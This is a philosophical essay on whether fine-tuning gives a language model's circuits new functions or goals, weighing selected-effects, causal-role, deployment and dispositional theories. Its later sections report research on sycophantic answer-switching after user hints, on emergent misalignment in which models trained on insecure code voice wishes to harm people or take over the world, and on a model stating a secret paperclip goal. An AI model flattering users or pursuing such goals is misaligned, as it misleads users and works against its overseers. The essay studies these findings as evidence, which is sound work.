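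Milk production has a similar arrangement. An enzyme in the liver and other organs normally makes one kind of sugar compound. In the mammary gland, a protein called α-lactalbumin combines with this enzyme and switches it to making lactose, the sugar in milk. The protein isn't an enzyme, so it works rather like a wrapper. Gould and Vrba describe α-lactalbumin as an adaptation for making lactose "together with" the older enzyme, although they call the heron's wing only an exaptation. Apparently even they find it natural to attribute the new function to old and new parts together when neither could do the job alone.

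Researchers can sometimes separate what fine-tuning added from the rest of a network. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Panigrahi and colleagues, who copied the tuned values of 0.01 per cent of the weights into a base model. This model kept more than 95 per cent of the tuned model's accuracy. But those few weights depend almost entirely on the old network, much as α-lactalbumin depends on the enzyme.

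It is also possible to divide a network this way on paper when no such division exists inside it. *TuCo* (2025) measures what fine-tuning contributes at each layer $l$ by giving the tuned layer and the base layer the same input $x$ and subtracting one output from the other:

$$\text{FTC}_l = f^{\text{FT}}(x,l) - f^{\text{PT}}(x,l)$$

This is a useful measure of how much tuning affects a particular response. But it doesn't require knowing what the circuits are, so it can't show that the old ones survived. If a base model outputs 4 and a tuned model outputs 7, the difference is 3 whether the tuned model added three to the old count or learned to count *b*s from scratch.

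Experiments that change a network's activity are better evidence. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, when a model stops and tries another approach. In the base model Llama-3.1-8B, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with text shortly before a backtrack. Adding this pattern to the activity of a reasoning model tuned from the same base made it write words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model didn't. The base model already had the pattern, and tuning seems to have added a response to it, so the response is a better candidate for a new function than the pattern is.

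The study covered only one reasoning model, and that model sometimes backtracked without the signal or had the signal without backtracking. DeepSeek had fine-tuned it to copy another model's reasoning, so on the strict reading of selection, even the new response lacks a function. An old structure clearly has a new use here, but whether the new part has a function depends on how the training worked.

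Fine-tuning won't always add the new part after the old one. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that replacing a tuned model's activity at a chosen layer with its base model's activity can reverse the tuned behaviour. This suggests that the later layers can still perform their old function when they receive the old input, and that the important changes are in earlier layers.

The box-tracking circuit that Prakash and colleagues studied is a harder case, because it gained its extra components through tuning on arithmetic. If training kept these components because of what they did, it was because they helped with arithmetic, perhaps by carrying better information about positions in a text, and not because they helped track boxes. A circuit can therefore change without acquiring a new function in the task that researchers studied.

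Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to a whole configuration of weights, according to its role in reducing the loss during training. On this view, the argument from shallowness fails because changing even one weight produces a new configuration. But the view doesn't help us find out which effects tuning selected for, or which part is at fault when something goes wrong.

The whole network is the right place to look for a goal, though. Butlin's condition for having a goal is about how a system learned to produce its outputs, and it doesn't require any particular circuit to have a new function. A heron can learn to fish in a new place with the same wings and posture. So the network could have a new goal even if no old circuit acquired a new function.

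### Circuits that tuning never changed

Suppose tuning rewards a model for correct answers about boxes, and the box-tracking circuit contributes to every correct answer but never changes. Purifying selection removes harmful variants that actually occur, so if no variant of the circuit occurred, tuning did not maintain it by purifying selection. This is true even if training would have penalised any change that damaged the circuit.

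Philosophers have argued about a similar case. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* discusses Philip Kitcher's example of moths with a wing pattern that camouflages them. A few moths with even better patterns appear, but they die for an unrelated reason, such as insecticide. The old pattern survives by accident rather than by recent selection, yet Kitcher thinks its function is still camouflage. Peter Godfrey-Smith, by contrast, accepts that if traits persist mostly through inertia, many of the functions people attribute to them don't exist.

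Capraru sides with Kitcher and drops the requirement of natural selection. On this view, a trait has a function, roughly, if its past performance helps explain why present examples of it exist. The moths' trait meets this condition because each generation had to avoid being eaten to produce the next. An untouched circuit fits less well, because weights don't decay through disuse, so the circuit's contribution to good answers may not explain why it is still there.

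A small calculation shows why stillness tells us so little. Suppose a weight $w$ affects the loss like this:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}k(w-w^*)^2$$

Here $w^*$ is the best value and $k$ measures how strongly the weight affects the loss. With a step size of $\eta$, each training step changes $w$ by $-\eta k(w-w^*)$. The weight therefore doesn't move if it is already at its best value or if it has no effect on the loss ($k = 0$).

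The two cases behave differently when something disturbs the weight. Suppose another part of training pushes it 0.5 away from $w^*$. If $k$ is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the distance shrinks to 0.4 after one step, then to 0.32, and so on. If $k$ is zero, the distance stays at 0.5.

Each batch of examples pushes a network's weights in a slightly different direction, so training constantly disturbs them. When later steps undo a disturbance because it made rewarded answers less likely, training has maintained the circuit in a fairly literal sense, which is not true of a weight that never moved. Training corrects one network instead of removing the worse members of a population, but feedback still preserves the circuit because of what the circuit does.

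Researchers could test whether rewards can maintain a circuit by slightly damaging it partway through tuning, then continuing with and without the rewards that depend on it. They would need to switch off any penalty for drifting from the base model, since that could also restore the circuit. If the circuit recovered only in the run with those rewards, this would show that they can maintain it. To show that the rewards did maintain it in the original run, researchers would also have to find disturbances that the training had undone.

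Tuning can also make a model use a circuit more often without changing the circuit. If a model sometimes looks back at the text to find what is in a box and sometimes guesses, reinforcement learning will favour looking back because it is right more often. Looking back may depend on an old circuit whose weights never changed. In that case, the new function most plausibly belongs to whatever makes the model look back instead of guessing.

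### Functions that disappear

A circuit can persist without anything maintaining it, so its survival is weak evidence that it still has its old function. A vestige is a structure that remains after losing a function. Paul Griffiths, whom Capraru quotes, defines vestiges relative to a particular function, so a penguin's flipper can be a vestige with respect to flight and still have diving as its function.

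Griffiths's test depends on how fast useless traits decay. Capraru objects that a useless trait may not decay at all if the same gene also controls something useful. It is also unclear why a slow mutation rate should let a trait keep its function for longer. Capraru proposes instead that ostrich wings lost the function of flight when ancient flights stopped being relevant to explaining why present-day ostriches have wings. This relevance can fade gradually, and it doesn't depend on how much the wings have shrunk.

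Structures can remain well preserved after they lose a function. According to Wistow, humans have two crystallin genes that are still largely intact, but there is no evidence that the body uses them to make proteins. Octopuses and their relatives have a lens protein that evolved from an enzyme and has lost almost all of its enzyme activity. Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Structure of a Highly Active Cephalopod S-crystallin Mutant*, identified four mutations that could restore that activity. This is no reason to think that the ordinary lens protein is still supposed to work as an enzyme.

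When a little further training revives an ability that tuning had suppressed, this shows that the machinery survived, but not that it had kept its function. The units that Lee and colleagues found for producing abusive text, which DPO bypassed but barely altered, may be vestiges that no longer have that function.

Old circuits may still have other functions. *Molecular evolution of anthocyanin pigmentation genes following losses of flower color* looked at plants whose flowers had lost a group of pigments. The pigment genes were still under purifying selection, though weaker than before, which suggests that they have other uses in the plant. Similarly, a unit that once helped a model write insults could also help it recognise an angry message.

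### A new use that nobody selected

Interpretability researchers usually find out what a circuit does now, which isn't always what training selected it for. *On causal roles and selected effects* likewise argues that what a stretch of DNA does is only a candidate for its selected-effects function until someone connects that activity with past survival and reproduction.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to a wrong option when the user adds something like "I think the answer is B". Most of the base models already followed such hints in plain text, so tuning probably did not teach these models to please people. In most of the models tested, a few attention heads caused much of the switching. Replacing some of these heads' weights in a tuned model with the base model's weights hardly changed how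 often it switched.

The base models rarely gave in to hints when the question was formatted as a chat, mainly because they rarely answered correctly in that format to begin with. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one base model on about 200 ordinary examples of assistant replies, none containing a hint. It then gave in at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples.

The argument from shallowness is strongest here. The tuning brought an old circuit into use in a new setting, but it didn't give the circuit the function of agreeing with users. Following hints can't have been rewarded in those 200 examples, because they contained no hints.

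Later reinforcement learning made the models more sensitive to hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two of the models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this training. For hints like "I think the answer is B", the swap moved each version 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level of sensitivity. Much of the change therefore seems to lie in what feeds into the old heads rather than in the heads themselves.

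This added sensitivity could have a new function, but we can't tell from its growth what that function is. If training rewarded agreeing with users, the function might be to agree with them. If the rewards came from tasks where paying closer attention to the user's words helped, giving in to a bad hint would be a side effect. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know which answers the training rewarded and whether following a hint helped produce them.

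## What the causal-role account says

Someone can find out how a few attention heads make a model give in to a bad hint without knowing which answers its training rewarded. The causal-role account was made for explanations of this kind. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that the heart's function explains how animals circulate their blood, and that philosophers had been wrong to use functions to explain why animals have parts such as hearts.

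### From a capacity to its parts

The analysis starts with something a whole system can do, such as an assembly line's capacity to make chairs. The analyst breaks this capacity into simpler tasks and shows how people or machines make a chair by doing them in the right order. If one worker's drilling helps explain how the line makes chairs, then drilling is that worker's function on the line. The worker may also hum, but humming is not that worker's function because it doesn't help explain how the line makes chairs.

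More exactly, a part $x$ of a system $s$ has the function of doing $\phi$, relative to an analysis $A$ of the system's capacity to do $\psi$, if and only if

- $x$ is capable of doing $\phi$ in $s$; and
- $A$ appropriately and adequately explains the capacity of $s$ to do $\psi$, in part by appealing to $x$'s capacity to do $\phi$.

For the heart, $\phi$ is pumping and $\psi$ is transporting food, oxygen and waste. The analyst can then explain pumping through the functions of the valves and the muscle, and continue until ordinary physical laws explain what the smallest parts do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a similar project for neural networks, in which researchers link components and patterns of activity to capacities such as translating or doing arithmetic.

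A part can have a function without being indispensable. Cummins points out that a person's left kidney has the function of removing waste even though the right one could do it alone. The same point applies to neural networks, where other components often compensate when researchers switch one off.

The causal-role definition of a function doesn't mention the past, so two networks with identical weights have identical functions, even if one is a swamp duplicate with no training history. A student network that gives exactly the same answers as its teacher has the same capacities, but its parts would have different functions if it produced those answers by a different internal route.

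Cummins also argued that what a part does can't explain why it is there, but this argument works less well for networks than for animals. Some single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a structure that expels excess water. Those in fresh water would burst without it. Some species in the sea also have one, even though they tend to lose water, and the explanation for its presence is almost certainly the same. Cummins concluded that an organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, whatever the vacuole does, and that natural selection can weed out bad genetic plans but can't alter them.

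Training does alter the plan, because a step of reinforcement learning changes a network's weights in response to the reward its answer earned. What a disposition did can therefore help explain why the network has it now. Even for organisms, *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (McClamrock, 1993) argues that Cummins misrepresented how evolutionary explanations use functions.

The causal-role account can still hold if this argument fails, because it is about how a system works, not how it came to work that way. Millikan treats causal-role function and selected-effects function as separate notions with different aims. A researcher could use Cummins's notion to explain how a tuned model answers a question, and Millikan's to explain why the tuning left it answering that way.

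### The parts of a tuned model

If a circuit does the same work after tuning as before, it keeps its function. The box-tracking heads therefore have the same function in Llama-7B and in its tuned versions, even where tuning made the model more accurate.

A small addition can still have a function that nothing in the base model had. The wrapper in the letter-counting model, which adds three to the old count of *a*s, is an example. What each part is for depends on which capacity of the tuned model we want to explain:

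| Capacity to explain | Function of the old circuit | Function of the added neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Counting *a*s | Count the *a*s | None (they get in the way) |
| Counting *b*s when there are three more *b*s than *a*s | Supply a number to start from | Add three |
| Giving a predictable wrong answer when the gap isn't three | Supply a number to start from | Add three regardless |

The old circuit counts *a*s in every row, but in the second row the counting contributes to something the base model couldn't do. We could call that a new function or a new use of an old function. Either way, the circuit didn't have to change, and we don't have to show that training preserved it for its new role. The argument that shallow tuning can't create new functions therefore takes fewer steps to refute on the causal-role account than on the selected-effects account.

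Whether the whole model has a new capacity also depends on how we describe the capacity. For Cummins, a system has a capacity if it would behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A base model may not answer a question presented alone, but it will probably answer one that comes after a page of questions with their answers. Tuning doesn't give the model the capacity to answer a question after such a page, but it may well give it the capacity to answer a question presented alone. The case for a new capacity is stronger for the small puzzle-solving model, which could solve some of the hardest problems only after reinforcement learning.

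The causal-role account also avoids the problem of telling truth from approval. Suppose a component registers what most people believe about a subject. It helps the model give true answers when most people are right and please them when they are wrong. A selected-effects theorist has to work out which of these effects the tuning selected for. A causal-role theorist can accept both as functions, each relative to a different capacity of the model, but this leaves open whether the model is aiming at truth or approval.

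We can't use Cummins's definition to identify a system's aims. A model that can write both polite and abusive replies has both capacities, and nothing in the definition makes either of them a goal. On this account, the network as a whole has a function only if it is part of something larger, just as Cummins would assign a function to a whole organism only within a hive, a corporation or an ecosystem. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) describe this tradition as one that discards the teleological side of function. If tuning did give a network a goal, causal-role analysis could show how the network pursues it, but we would need other evidence that it is a goal.

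### Too many functions and too few faults

Critics usually complain that the account is too liberal. Dong and Piccinini point out that neurons produce heat as well as signals, but nobody thinks producing heat is their function. Tugby collects further examples, from other philosophers, of effects we don't usually call functions. Mist helps produce rainbows, rocks help widen river deltas, and cancer-causing genes help damage the body. Similarly, every calculation a language model performs slightly warms the room its computers are in.

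Cummins considered a case of this kind. The heartbeat explains the circulatory system's throbbing noise, so the heart seems to have the function of making that noise. Cummins replied that the value of an analysis depends on how much simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, how different in kind they are, and how complicated the parts' organisation must be to produce the whole's capacity. Explaining a noise as the sum of smaller noises does poorly by these criteria, as does explaining heat as the sum of smaller amounts of heat.

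Neural networks fit the causal-role account very well. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) notes that individual neurons do simple arithmetic, and that looking at one alone doesn't reveal what it contributes to the network's behaviour. The neurons need a great deal of organisation to turn that arithmetic into a correct answer about the capital of Australia. Cummins admits that there is no sharp line between analyses that justify talk of functions and those that don't.

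These criteria exclude trivial effects but not harmful ones. Tumour growth is complicated, and so is the process by which attention heads turn a bad hint into a wrong answer. This seems acceptable for the study of networks. A researcher who wants to stop hints from changing a model's answers needs to know which parts of the model produce that behaviour, and the search is the same whether or not the behaviour is welcome.

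Tugby also objects that, on this account, a part's function depends on what interests the observer. This is only partly true, because the observer chooses the capacity but the facts determine which parts contribute to it. So the claim "tuning gave this circuit a new function" is incomplete until we name the capacity.

Malfunction is harder to explain, because for Cummins a part that loses an ability also loses the function. Brandon Conley (2023), as summarised by Dong and Piccinini, proposes that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. On his view, a stopped heart is malfunctioning because other hearts pump blood.

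Finding the right comparison for a deployed model is hard. A company may run 10,000 copies of one file, and if a head passes on the wrong position for some prompts, it does so in every copy, so it is normal compared with its duplicates. Networks from separate training runs may have no matching head. We could instead compare the head with its own record. If it passes on the right position for 95 prompts in 100, the other five are departures from its usual role. But this works only where errors are rare, because a model that repeats the myth about knuckles nearly every time would have no fault in that respect by this standard.

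Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists who explain how bodies work rely partly on a notion of normal, proper function, which differs from Cummins's original notion. People who explain how networks work may need a similar notion, since they also talk about components that fail. Some philosophers have therefore kept Cummins's way of analysing a system but taken the standard for proper function from elsewhere.

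### Standards from designers and users

The people who make and use a model are an obvious source for such a standard. Cummins mostly leaves their intentions out of scientific explanation, but allows that regular use can give a thing a function. Suppose a piece of a ruined building fell where its shadow happens to show the time, and local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Telling the time is now its function, although nobody put it there for that purpose. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that philosophers disagree about whether an artefact's function comes from its designers' intentions or from its users' goals and practices.

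*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* accepts both sources. A system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component's deployment function is what it does to help the system perform its own. For instance, a circuit in a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions might have the function of carrying information about which cities are capitals. The analysis has the same structure as Cummins's, except that the people who deploy the system determine which capacity counts.

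Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) takes the opposite view of such components. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argues that the components of an opaque network have no functions derived from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. It is hard to see how engineers could intend a circuit to track capitals if they didn't know it was there.

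The example of Roman concrete is meant to answer this. The concrete survives in the sea because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The builders knew nothing about the plates, yet it seems natural to say that the minerals had the function of forming them, since that is how the minerals served the builders' purpose. The builders' intention was about the concrete, and the minerals got their function from what they contributed to the concrete.

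The example is persuasive, but it doesn't clearly separate intention from history. Builders presumably kept using mixtures that lasted and abandoned those that crumbled, so a selected-effects theorist could say that the minerals have their function because their effects helped to preserve the recipe. The first batch would be a better test. If someone poured an untried mixture into a harbour, hoping it would last, and it did, its minerals would have a deployment function at once but no history of selection. Hurshman could reply that the minerals in that batch were a lucky benefit, like a nose's ability to hold up glasses.

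Much depends on what we want the function to explain. A sundial has a pointer because somebody believed it would cast a useful shadow. No such belief explains why a circuit is in a network, which favours Hurshman's view. But if a function only has to explain how a system does what people want from it, the engineers' ignorance doesn't matter.

Deployment functions allow for error in components as well as in whole systems. A circuit that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning, and one that carries the wrong information about capitals misrepresents them. The contribution has to be characteristic because a component that had a function only while it contributed would lose that function when it stopped, as it does on Cummins's account. We therefore have to look at what the component usually does, which raises the difficulties with Conley's comparison again.

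The paper's other main argument is that deployment functions suit the aims of interpretability research. Researchers mostly want to predict failures and improve models at the tasks people now use them for, so current use is a more relevant standard for them than training. This is true of much of their work. But nobody deploys a chatbot to agree with users' mistakes, so the heads that make it do so have no deployment function in that respect. Researchers still want to know what those heads contribute, and Cummins's broader notion of function fits that research better.

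### Functions that presuppose goals

On goal-contribution theories, a part has a function only in relation to a goal. Tugby defends an influential version that Christopher Boorse gave in 1976. On this version, a part performs a function at a particular time if what it is doing then causally contributes to a goal of a goal-directed system. This excludes the cancer-causing genes, because damage to the body doesn't contribute to survival.

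Boorse distinguishes performing a function from having one. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs the function of protecting a soldier, but that isn't the book's function, because it doesn't do this regularly. Boorse also uses what is typical to explain malfunction, so a heart is faulty if it can't do what hearts typically do. Critics asked whether a stopped heart would still be faulty if a pandemic stopped most hearts. Boorse replied that we should count hearts over a longer period, in which most hearts beat. A longer period wouldn't help with a flaw that a frozen model has had since its release, because the flaw would be present throughout.

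Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini's 2017 version defines functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms. Those goals include survival, development, reproduction and helping others, and *Functional Mechanisms* adds any non-biological goals that organisms pursue. The theory therefore covers artefacts. If a chatbot regularly helps people find facts, that is one of its functions. Its circuits can have functions too, although all the goals belong to people.

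*Teleological Functions* refines the theory to deal with an example from Elselijn Kingma. A stomach may stop digesting food because its owner is running hard or because poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. The proposed explanation is that the body has limited resources and the runner's muscles need the blood more urgently. The same idea could apply to a chatbot. Skipping a check may be a reasonable trade-off when the user needs a reply within two seconds, but a chatbot that skips it with plenty of time is malfunctioning.

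Even on these theories, a thing can have a function without having a goal of its own. In Tugby's examples, a coat peg has a function in people's lives but is far too simple to have a goal, whereas a homing missile plausibly has one. If tuning gives a network's circuits new functions, those functions must depend on some goal, but that goal may belong to the users. We would need evidence that the network itself has the goal of answering truthfully before we could say that a circuit serves that goal.

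### Whose goal it is

A company that deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions has a goal that sets a standard for the chatbot's answers. A coat peg that drops coats also fails by its owner's standard, but nobody thinks it was trying to hold them. A guided missile is different because it changes course when its target moves. If it locks on to the wrong ship, it fails the people who launched it but may still be on its way to achieving its own goal. The missile's goal can differ from theirs only because it depends on how the missile behaves and not just on what people wanted from it.

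Suppose a law firm uses an unmodified base model to continue draft contracts, and then a hospital starts using the same model to answer patients' questions. The weights stay the same, and so do the probabilities of the model's replies to any given text. The deployment account implies that the model and some of its circuits have a new function from the first day the hospital uses it. If this new function were also a new goal, the hospital would have given the model that goal by deciding to use it, before sending it any text.

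An advertiser could use the model to write misleading claims while a regulator uses another copy of the same file to detect them. One tool can have both functions. But if those functions were goals, the two copies would have conflicting goals that made no difference to how they responded to the same text.

In practice, people who put a base model to a new use also change its input. The hospital would probably place a sample conversation before each question, so that the model continues it with an answer. The hospital might also add a program that checks each answer against a medical database and requests another whenever the check fails. The combination would keep trying until it produced an acceptable answer, which makes it more like the missile than the coat peg. But the persistence comes from the checking program. The base model's function is to supply possible answers, and without the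 program it would supply one and stop.

Fine-tuning could build some of this persistence into the weights by making the model more likely to check its answer and try again. The developers' goal would then affect what the model does as well as how people judge it. If the model kept checking when a user would have preferred a quick guess, it would no longer be following that user's standard.

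## What the dispositional account says

A disposition is a fact about what something would do in certain conditions. A wine glass is disposed to break if dropped, even if nobody ever drops it, and a model can be disposed to check its answers. *Functions* (Bigelow and Pargetter 1987) bases an account of function on dispositions. On this account, as on the causal-role account, a network's training history doesn't determine what its parts are for. But a well-chosen prompt can make a base model behave much like a tuned one, so it is hard to say whether tuning creates a disposition or only makes an old one easier to trigger.

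### Functions as propensities

A bee's sting has a clear function, although most bees never sting anything. A part's function therefore can't consist in what the part will actually do. Bigelow and Pargetter compare functions with biological fitness. Lightning may kill the fittest deer in a herd, because fitness is only a tendency to survive and reproduce in a certain environment. They propose that a part likewise has a function when it gives its bearer a greater propensity to survive in its natural habitat.

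Suppose deer with sharp hearing have a 70 per cent chance of surviving the winter in their usual forest, and otherwise identical deer have a 60 per cent chance. Sharp hearing then has a function, even in a deer that dies that winter. Bigelow and Pargetter leave open how much a trait has to raise the chance of survival.

Defenders of the dispositional account think it makes functions better at explaining things. If a part's having a function just means that it helped earlier animals survive, it is circular to say that those animals survived because the part had that function. A propensity can explain survival, much as fragility can explain why a glass broke. *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995), which defends the selected-effects account, objects that the dispositional account doesn't address the problem the selected-effects account was developed to solve. The objection has some force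 for tuned models. If we learn that a model is now disposed to give true answers, we still don't know whether the tuning made it so.

The sound of the heart is an awkward case for this account. Doctors use it to diagnose illness, so it now helps people survive, but it seems wrong to say that one of the heart's functions is to alert doctors. Bigelow and Pargetter reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping. They suggest that a careful version of the account might exclude such automatic contributions, but they don't supply one. Tuned models could have many features of this kind. For example, if careful working makes a model's answers long, and some users choose the model because long answers look thorough, the length helps the model only as a by-product of the working.

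### Survival and habitat for a model

A file of weights doesn't have to do anything to survive, so the biological definition doesn't apply to it directly. For manufactured things, Bigelow and Pargetter are drawn to a version in which selection replaces survival. A feature has a function if its effects make people likely to select the thing that has the feature. This depends on what people would choose now, even if the original designer never intended that purpose.

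A chatbot's habit of answering truthfully would therefore have a function if it made users more likely to choose the chatbot. Flattery could have a function for the same reason. The selected-effects account left it unclear whether past training favoured truth or approval, and the dispositional account leaves it similarly unclear which of the two present users favour.

The choice of habitat matters too. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that "natural habitat" is vague, especially for domestic animals. They say that when an environment suddenly changes, we still treat the old one as natural for a while and eventually switch to the new one. The natural habitat of a chatbot is presumably a conversation in the format its developers used for tuning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left the usual chat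 formatting out of the request. The model treated the request as text inside a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. They say that outside the chat format, tuned models generally write much like base models, though there are exceptions.

A part's habitat is whatever surrounds it. Bigelow and Pargetter describe an organ's natural habitat as a "functioning, healthy" system of other organs, which seems to rely on the idea of function that they are trying to define. Their account is still useful for networks, because tuning can change a circuit's surroundings without changing the circuit. They accept that a useless structure can gain a function when its environment changes, so an untouched circuit could gain one as soon as tuning made the rest of the network use it to produce answers that people want. It could lose one just as quickly. The units for abusive text that DPO bypassed would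 have no function in the tuned model's normal setting.

### Returning to the path

A disposition needs more structure before it looks like a goal. Glass is disposed to break, but breaking isn't its goal. Philosophers who define goals by behaviour usually look for two properties, persistence and plasticity, which Lee and McShea (2020) set out to measure in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. Persistence is a tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity is a tendency to reach the same outcome from many starting points. A homing torpedo shows persistence when it turns back towards a ship after the noise of passing whales draws it off course. It shows plasticity if it can find the ship starting from either the south or the west.

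Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more often something moves towards the goal than chance would predict. If 65 of a bacterium's 100 moves bring it closer to sugar, and random swimming would give 50, the bacterium has a clear bias towards the sugar. They measure plasticity by how much longer the path gets as the starting point moves further from the goal, compared with a straight line to the goal.

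The same measures could work for a model that repairs programs, with the number of failing tests as the distance from the goal. To test persistence, we could secretly undo one of the model's corrections halfway through. A persistent model will find the fault again and correct it, while one that has memorised a sequence of commands will carry on with the next command. To test plasticity, we could start the model on programs with different faults and count the extra steps it needs.

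These measures don't establish whether something has a goal. A ball pushed up any side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, but few people think the ball has a goal. Lee and McShea treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and offer no cut-off. They find that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, so a model could have a lot of one and little of the other.

McShea has also argued that something outside a goal-directed thing guides it, as the concentration of sugar in the water guides the bacterium. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges this theory as an account of living things. If McShea's theory holds for language models, though, we can't deny that a prompted base model is goal-directed merely because its direction comes from the prompt, since the failing tests also guide a tuned model from outside.

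### The goals that best explain behaviour

Interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also derives a system's goals from its behaviour. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain the view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires are the best explanation of it. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. The system's internal workings matter only through the behaviour they produce. If someone fills a kettle, finds the teabags missing and walks to the shop, we explain these actions by a desire for tea and a belief that the shop sells it.

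In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein accept that coding agents fit this picture quite well. The agents split a large task into smaller ones, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But the goal usually comes from the user's prompt, each session starts without memories of the last, and several stages of training and instruction shape the behaviour with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is an open question whether models have stable dispositions to act.

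They consider instability potentially the most serious problem, because a slightly different prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that every session creates a separate agent, so that a session playing chess has the goal of winning and a session writing poetry doesn't. This may explain behaviour within a session well, but it would make the prompt the source of most goals. The other reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different behaviour. Fine-tuning could have created such a goal. But almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody, so the explanation is useful only if it predicts what the model would refuse to do, or would do differently for another user.

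### Whether a prompt reveals a goal or creates one

In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a simple assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The weights stayed the same. Suppose that a base model gives a helpful answer to 20 per cent of questions alone and 85 per cent after the samples, and that a tuned model gives one to 90 per cent with no samples. If $c$ is the set of samples, $x$ the question and $y$ the answer, then roughly

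$$p_{\text{base}}(y \mid c, x) \approx p_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)$$

If this held for every question, tuning would have done little more than build the samples into the weights.

On the dispositional account, the base model was in a sense disposed to help all along. Its weights determine how it would respond to every possible prompt, just as sugar's structure determines what it would do in water, and sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet. The fourteen conversations play the role of the water, so tuning gives the model only a new trigger for a disposition it already had.

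But having a disposition differs from being disposed to acquire it. Soft clay isn't brittle, for example, even though firing it in a kiln would make it brittle. The sample conversations do more than trigger one helpful answer. They change how the model responds to each new question while they remain in its input, much as firing changes how clay responds to being dropped. The prompted base model therefore has a temporary disposition to help, which the unprompted model was only disposed to acquire.

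Another reason to distinguish being able to play a character from having its goals is that the same base model can continue a conversation as a liar or a saboteur. If every character it could play gave it a goal, it would already have the goals of helping people, harming them, and much else, and describing its goals would be uninformative. Tuning makes one of these possible dispositions the default. In that sense the tuned model has a new disposition, even if it relies entirely on mechanisms the base model already had.

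However, a default is not necessarily a goal, as a web browser's default home page shows. A default that disappears at the first contrary instruction is poor evidence of a goal. We can compare the tuned model with the prompted base model in three respects: how many situations the disposition appears in, how well it resists prompts that push the other way, and whether the model will give anything up for it, such as effort or reward.

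### How far a narrow change spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code in simple programming tasks made it behave badly in situations unrelated to code. It sometimes produced text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues mention a stranger example of the same kind, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the late nineteenth century.

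Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would write the training examples. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names is more likely to be living in the past. On a strong version of this idea, fine-tuning works like Bayes's rule, with each example as evidence about the writer:

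$$P(\text{character} \mid \text{example}) \propto P(\text{character})\,P(\text{example} \mid \text{character})$$

Suppose a network starts with a 1 per cent probability that the assistant is malicious and a 99 per cent probability that it is helpful. A malicious assistant would insert a security flaw 80 per cent of the time, and a helpful one would do so by accident 5 per cent of the time. Each flawed program in the tuning data then multiplies the odds of malice by 16. The probability of malice rises to 14 per cent after one example, 72 per cent after two and 98 per cent after three. Actual tuning takes far more examples. Marks and colleagues think this strong version of the account goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

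If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant is about as likely to write it as a malicious one. The dispositional account therefore predicts that training on such examples shouldn't shift the odds that the assistant is malicious. Researchers tested this by training a model on the same code with the prompts changed to request security flaws, and it didn't become broadly misaligned. Because the code was the same, this is strong evidence that the spread of misalignment depends on what the code implied about its writer.

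Other researchers looked for the cause inside versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, and found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona" feature. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened this pattern and decreased when they weakened it. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. A separate study found directions in language models' activity that correspond to traits such as evil and sycophancy, and both prompts and training moved models along them. This supports comparing tuning to a prompt built into the weights, at least for these traits.

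*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an even less direct kind of spread. The training text consisted only of third-person stories about human characters, which gave no direct evidence about what the assistant was like, but the assistant still picked up traits from characters who resembled it.

Emergent misalignment also separates the dispositional account from the selected-effects account. Training on insecure code didn't reward attempts to take over the world, so it can't have selected for that goal. A dispositional theorist could still attribute the goal to the model if the model pursued it persistently and by varied means. But merely saying that it wants power falls far short of pursuing it. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with text about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example from stories and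 essays about dangerous AI, and the researchers think it extremely implausible that the tuning had encouraged it. What a model says about its goals may therefore come from its pretraining text.

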